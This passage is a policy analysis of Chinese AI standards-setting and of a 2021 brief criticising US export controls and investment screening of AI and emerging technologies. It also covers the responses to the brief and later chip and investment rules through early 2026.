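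Their argument is weakest inside China, where regulators can make a voluntary standard hard to refuse. A recent case also shows that when China leads work on an international standard, it does not necessarily use the same rules at home. China is leading an international SC 42 document on the risks of generative AI. Alibaba Cloud employees who contribute to it are also the main drafters of a Chinese standard on the same subject. They plan to borrow the international framework but change the technical requirements so much that the Chinese standard would not count as an adoption of the international document. Many Chinese experts at the December 2025 meeting wanted to publish the Chinese version first.

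A foreign developer could therefore follow the international document, written under Chinese leadership, and still have to do separate work for the Chinese market. Wilson had complained of the same problem in 2020, when only about a third of Chinese national standards came from international ones. In 2021 the Chinese government set a target of 85 percent alignment, which Sheehan and Feldgoise considered unrealistic.

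### Developments since 2025

The Commission has become more ambitious since it proposed a coordinating committee. In November 2025 it recommended that the United States lead international standards for autonomous systems, including humanoid robots, and that NIST receive money for a laboratory to develop biotechnology standards. It also wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for Chinese-made autonomous systems in American critical infrastructure, according to ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025). Sheehan and Feldgoise had asked for more American work in international bodies. The mandatory standards, by contrast, would be a security rule aimed at one country's products.

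The Americans would have competition on robot standards. The Chinese mirror committee is already drafting a six-level scale for grading "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body, and its experts are discussing identification codes for humanoid robots.

CSET concluded in December 2025 that China had become less open about its generative AI standards, often withholding the full text for months. TC260 had published drafts on data labelling and on training data in April 2024, and China completed both standards a year later. As of 19 December 2025, CSET still could not find a public copy of either final text, so outsiders could not check what had changed since the drafts.

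SESEC reported that in 2026 the mirror committee planned to extend its benchmarks for large models and computing power, and to set up working groups with leading companies in industries such as petrochemicals and car-making. The committee also wanted a test bed to check products against its standards on how AI software and hardware work together. If the resulting standards appear as slowly as TC260's data standards did, foreign developers may know their titles for months before they can read the requirements.

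## What did she argue about US controls on AI and other new technologies?

In the 2021 brief *Unfinished Business*, Rafaelof criticised the Commerce Department's unfinished list. The brief covers technology in general, but many of its examples come from AI, including startups, imagery software, chips and face recognition.

### How the two laws fit together

In August 2018, Congress passed two laws as part of the annual defence bill, largely because of Chinese efforts to acquire American technology. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) governs technology exports, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) governs foreign investment in the United States.

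Section 1758 of ECRA required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and that existing controls did not cover. Congress defined neither term. Hanke (2021), who helped write FIRRMA as a Senate aide, explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the drafters used "emerging" to mean the cutting-edge work of startups and other small companies. Foundational technologies were mature ones, such as older generations of semiconductors, which the government had stopped controlling although American companies still had valuable know-how.

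The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls, can add such a technology to its Commerce Control List. Exporters then need a licence to send it to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The technology also becomes a "critical technology" under FIRRMA, which allows CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, to examine certain minority stakes in companies that work on it. Since a rule change in late 2020, investors have had to report such a deal if the American company would need a licence to send them its technology.

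A hypothetical example shows what a listing changes. A Chinese fund wants to buy 10 percent of a Californian startup and take a seat on its board. The startup makes computer vision software that tracks moving objects across cameras. It holds no sensitive personal data and runs no critical infrastructure, either of which could give CFIUS other grounds to intervene.

If the software is not on the control list, CFIUS has no power to review the deal. The fund's director can then attend board meetings, hear the research plans and get to know the engineers. The startup can also sell its software to most customers in China without a licence.

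Now suppose BIS has listed this kind of software. The board seat lets CFIUS review the deal, and the two sides must report it before closing. CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation if it needs one. It may clear the deal or demand conditions, and the president can block it. The startup also needs an export licence before it gives the fund any of the listed software.

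The listing would matter less for other kinds of stake. CFIUS could not review a 10 percent holding that came with no board seat, no access to technical secrets and no say over the technology, even if the software were listed. If the fund bought the whole company, CFIUS could review the purchase either way, but without the listing the fund would not normally have to report it.

The link between the two laws was a late compromise. The Senate's version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS decide which technologies were essential to national security. According to Hanke, companies with business in China lobbied against this at the last minute, and House negotiators got the decision moved to Commerce. Hanke worked for the senator who wrote the bill, so his account comes from the side that lost. He also names ITI among the business groups that supported the final version, partly because it came with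 ECRA. Rafaelof was at ITI at the time, though there is no evidence that she worked on the bill, and three years later she was criticising the results of the compromise.

### The missing lists

BIS began with emerging technologies. In November 2018 it asked for public comment on 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including biotechnology, robotics and quantum technology. The AI category had eleven entries, from computer vision and natural language processing to AI chips. Companies, academics and other experts sent 246 responses. When Rafaelof wrote, two and a half years later, BIS still had not finished its list.

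BIS had done even less about foundational technologies. It waited until August 2020 to ask for comments. It suggested no technologies then and asked the public how to define the term. Rafaelof counted 54 comments and found no further action by BIS.

She did find some new controls. In January 2020 BIS put a one-year restriction on AI software that analyses geospatial imagery (pictures of the earth's surface tied to map positions), and a year later it renewed the restriction. It did not say whether the software counted as an emerging technology under ECRA. In June 2020 it listed 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons as emerging technologies, but these came out of international negotiations and seemed unconnected to the 14 categories. Commerce had also revived an advisory committee of 19 members from industry and universities, which had met three times under its new mandate without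 any visible result.

Rafaelof thought the delay did harm in several ways. American companies could keep exporting technologies that a finished list might restrict. Investors could not tell which startups might later face restrictions. CFIUS had no complete guide to the riskiest deals in a very large market. She cited just over $17 billion of foreign investment in US AI startups in 2019 and 2020, and argued that clear definitions would probably have forced some of those investors to report their deals.

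### Technologies, companies and the "small yard"

The US government had come to favour the Entity List, which restricts named foreign organisations. Rafaelof thought the list was a powerful way to act against particular companies, such as Huawei, but that controls on a technology dealt better with a risk that went beyond a few known buyers.

Her main example was surveillance. BIS had added several surveillance companies to the Entity List on human rights and national security grounds. It had no controls on newer surveillance software, although it had included face and voice recognition among its sample technologies in 2018. An American supplier therefore needed a licence to sell such software to a listed company but not to an unlisted competitor. Rafaelof also expected listing companies and controlling technologies to help each other, since a clear way of identifying sensitive technologies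 would help BIS decide which companies to list.

In her conclusion, she used the phrase "small yard, high fence", which means controlling only a few technologies, but strictly. She took it from congressional testimony by Samm Sacks, one of her co-translators at DigiChina. Rafaelof argued that the United States had the tools to impose strict controls, but its agencies did not know which technologies the controls should cover.

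Rafaelof accepted that some of the 45 technologies might not need controls, but she did not say which. She asked BIS for a clear method of choosing and left BIS to design it. The 2018 samples included deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing, which together cover most of modern AI, so controlling all three would be very broad.

The brief ends with six questions for Congress and no formal recommendations. Rafaelof asked what had caused the delay, and whether Congress should work with Commerce's inspector general to investigate it. She also asked how much the missing lists had constrained CFIUS, how BIS could make better use of its advisory committee, how agencies could coordinate their decisions, and what further oversight Commerce needed. Finally, she asked whether Commerce should keep running export controls.

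Reuters reported on the brief before its release and treated it as the Commission's own report, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today as *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China’s military* (2021). Two weeks later, a group of Republican senators took up Rafaelof's last question. In a letter released by Senator Cotton's office (2021), they warned that Congress might move these tasks, and other export control powers, to another department. A House Republican task force had raised the idea before her brief, in September 2020.

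### Was CFIUS missing deals?

The $17 billion figure is the weakest in the brief. Rafaelof's endnote cites *From China to San Francisco* by Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021), which does not contain it. They found that 3,029 US AI startups had raised $55 billion and that 31 percent of the investors were foreign. Multiplying the two gives $17.05 billion, which is probably where the number came from. But the 31 percent is a share of investors, not of money, and the investments go back as far as 1998.

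Rafaelof added that undisclosed funding could be twice as large. Her source, CSET's *Tracking AI Investment*, estimated that the whole market, including domestic money, could be twice the size shown in public data. That would make undisclosed investment about equal to disclosed investment.

The $17 billion was meant to cover investors from every country, and Chinese investors accounted for little of the market. CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States* estimates that they contributed roughly $1.9 billion between 2000 and 2020, or 2.4 percent of disclosed investment, assuming all investors in a funding round paid equal amounts. In 2019 they took part in 2 percent of investments in US AI companies, down from 5 percent in 2016. These figures leave out investors who hid their involvement, and one board seat at the right company could matter more than the total. Still, they make the problem look much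 smaller than the $17 billion figure does.

Rafaelof reported that foreign direct investment in the United States fell by 37.7 percent in 2019. She acknowledged that uncertainty over the lists was unlikely to explain the whole drop, because investment was also declining worldwide.

Rafaelof acknowledged in the body of the brief that nobody knew how many reviews CFIUS had missed, although she wrote without qualification in her key findings that the lack of clarity "impedes" the committee. One of her cases shows that CFIUS could act without the lists. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors, even though BIS had not finished deciding which robots counted as emerging technology.

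Trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *BIS's ECRA Delay Not Significantly Hampering CFIUS Efforts, Lawyers Say* (2021) doubted that the delay had done much damage. "I don't really buy it that much," said Scott Flicker of the law firm Paul Hastings, though he made a possible exception for minority investments in fields such as AI and advanced biotechnology. CFIUS staff were reading press releases and company websites to find unreported deals.

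That exception covers the deals FIRRMA was supposed to catch. Hanke pointed out that CFIUS cannot review a minority stake in a technology company unless a critical technology is involved, even if it learns of the deal. He thought CFIUS had probably not reviewed any minority deals on the basis of Section 1758 in three years. Rafaelof had focused on mandatory reporting, but Hanke's point about legal power makes a stronger case. Neither could name a harmful deal that had escaped review.

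### Commerce's answer

Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of BIS, responded to the brief in September 2021 at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He complained of "misunderstandings" and said BIS had never planned a separate list. It was adding technologies to the existing control list, and had added 37 emerging ones in four rules between May 2019 and October 2020. Rafaelof had mentioned only two of those rules, which made BIS look less active than it was. Pelter also counted the AI imagery software among the 37, which settled a question she had left open. He said there were about 80 comments on foundational technologies, while her figure was 54, and he did not explain the difference.

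His figures also support part of her complaint. International groups of exporting countries had adopted 36 of the 37 controls, and BIS had been working through such groups long before ECRA. Commissioner Derek Scissors objected that Congress had not passed a new law just to have BIS carry on as before. When he asked how Congress should measure progress, Pelter said there was no specific number to aim for. Another commissioner, Michael Wessel, defended Rafaelof's work, saying, "I stand by what our staff has done."

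Kevin Wolf (2021) supported Pelter on the legal point in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He had run export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017 and had read the brief. He said that ECRA required a continuing process but not separate lists, whereas Rafaelof's table of unfinished tasks included creating and maintaining two such lists. Hanke replied, in effect, that lists were what FIRRMA's authors had envisioned. As a simple remedy, Wolf suggested that BIS mark the relevant entries on its control list or collect them on a web page.

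Wolf's larger objection was that nobody had defined the "national security" that the new controls were meant to protect. Engineers can take a missile apart and list the components that matter, but they cannot do that with AI, which consists largely of know-how and widely available products that cross borders every day. Wolf argued that nobody could say whether BIS was moving too slowly until the government decided what it wanted to prevent. He asked Congress to be patient but vigilant. For surveillance technology, he preferred controls on particular uses because most of the products were ordinary commercial goods.

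He and Pelter also warned about controls that only the United States imposes. If a foreign competitor sells the same product, China still gets it and the American company loses money it would have spent on research. Pelter gave the example of satellites, which Washington began to treat as military goods in 1999. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The stricter rules may not account for the whole drop, but companies told BIS that the rules were leading foreign customers to avoid American parts.

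International controls take time, however. Hanke estimated two to three years for one to pass through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses. A startup may raise money several times in that period. Cinelli noted in *Assessing Export Controls and Foreign Investment Review* that the countries approved controls on six technologies in December 2019, but BIS did not list them until October 2020. For those ten months the technologies did not count as critical, and CFIUS might have had no grounds to review investments in them.

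Giovanna Cinelli, an export control lawyer, also thought the two laws dealt with different risks. A company keeps control of a product's design and production when it exports the product, but gives up both when it sells itself. She and Hanke wanted Congress to loosen the link between the laws so that CFIUS or its member agencies could name sensitive technologies themselves.

Their proposal is better targeted than Rafaelof's request for faster lists. If CFIUS could name a type of AI software solely for its own reviews, it could review a Chinese fund's board seat at a startup without restricting the startup's exports. Wolf's concern about lost sales would then matter much less, though startups might still lose some foreign funding.

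### What happened after 2021

BIS never produced the two lists. In May 2022 it dropped the distinction between them and said in *Commerce Control List* (2022) that it would call everything it identified a "Section 1758 technology", with the same consequences for CFIUS as before. BIS conceded that sorting technologies into two categories had sometimes delayed controls, which was close to what Rafaelof had said, but it decided not to define the terms as she had wanted.

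The first case under the new approach was four marine toxins. New methods had made them easier to isolate and purify, though the toxins themselves occur in nature and are hardly an emerging technology. BIS added them to the control list in January 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). BIS continued to work item by item, asking in September 2022 for comments on machines that make peptides, the short chains of amino acids found in some toxins. It received five comments, according to the National Law Review, and one commenter said that the machines could not make most toxins.

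BIS took much broader action on AI hardware. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The chip limits are based on performance and apply to buyers across China, whether or not they are on the Entity List. Rafaelof had wanted more controls of this kind. Her brief had noted academic support for controlling chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips, which have more commercial uses, but BIS restricted both. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in 2023.

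The United States acted alone at first, but Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Wolf had recommended that a few producing countries agree on controls in this way. BIS used a similar approach in September 2024 for quantum computers and some other technologies.

Since then, the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have closed one of the gaps left by listing firms by name. Two months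 later it suspended that rule for a year during a trade truce with China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than those it had previously allowed.

The investment rules now cover American investment abroad as well as foreign investment in the US. Since January 2025, Americans have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, and have been barred from making others. Congress wrote a broader version of these rules into law in December 2025 and left the Treasury to work out the details. The US government has changed its AI export rules so often that those of early 2026 may no longer be in force by the end of the year.
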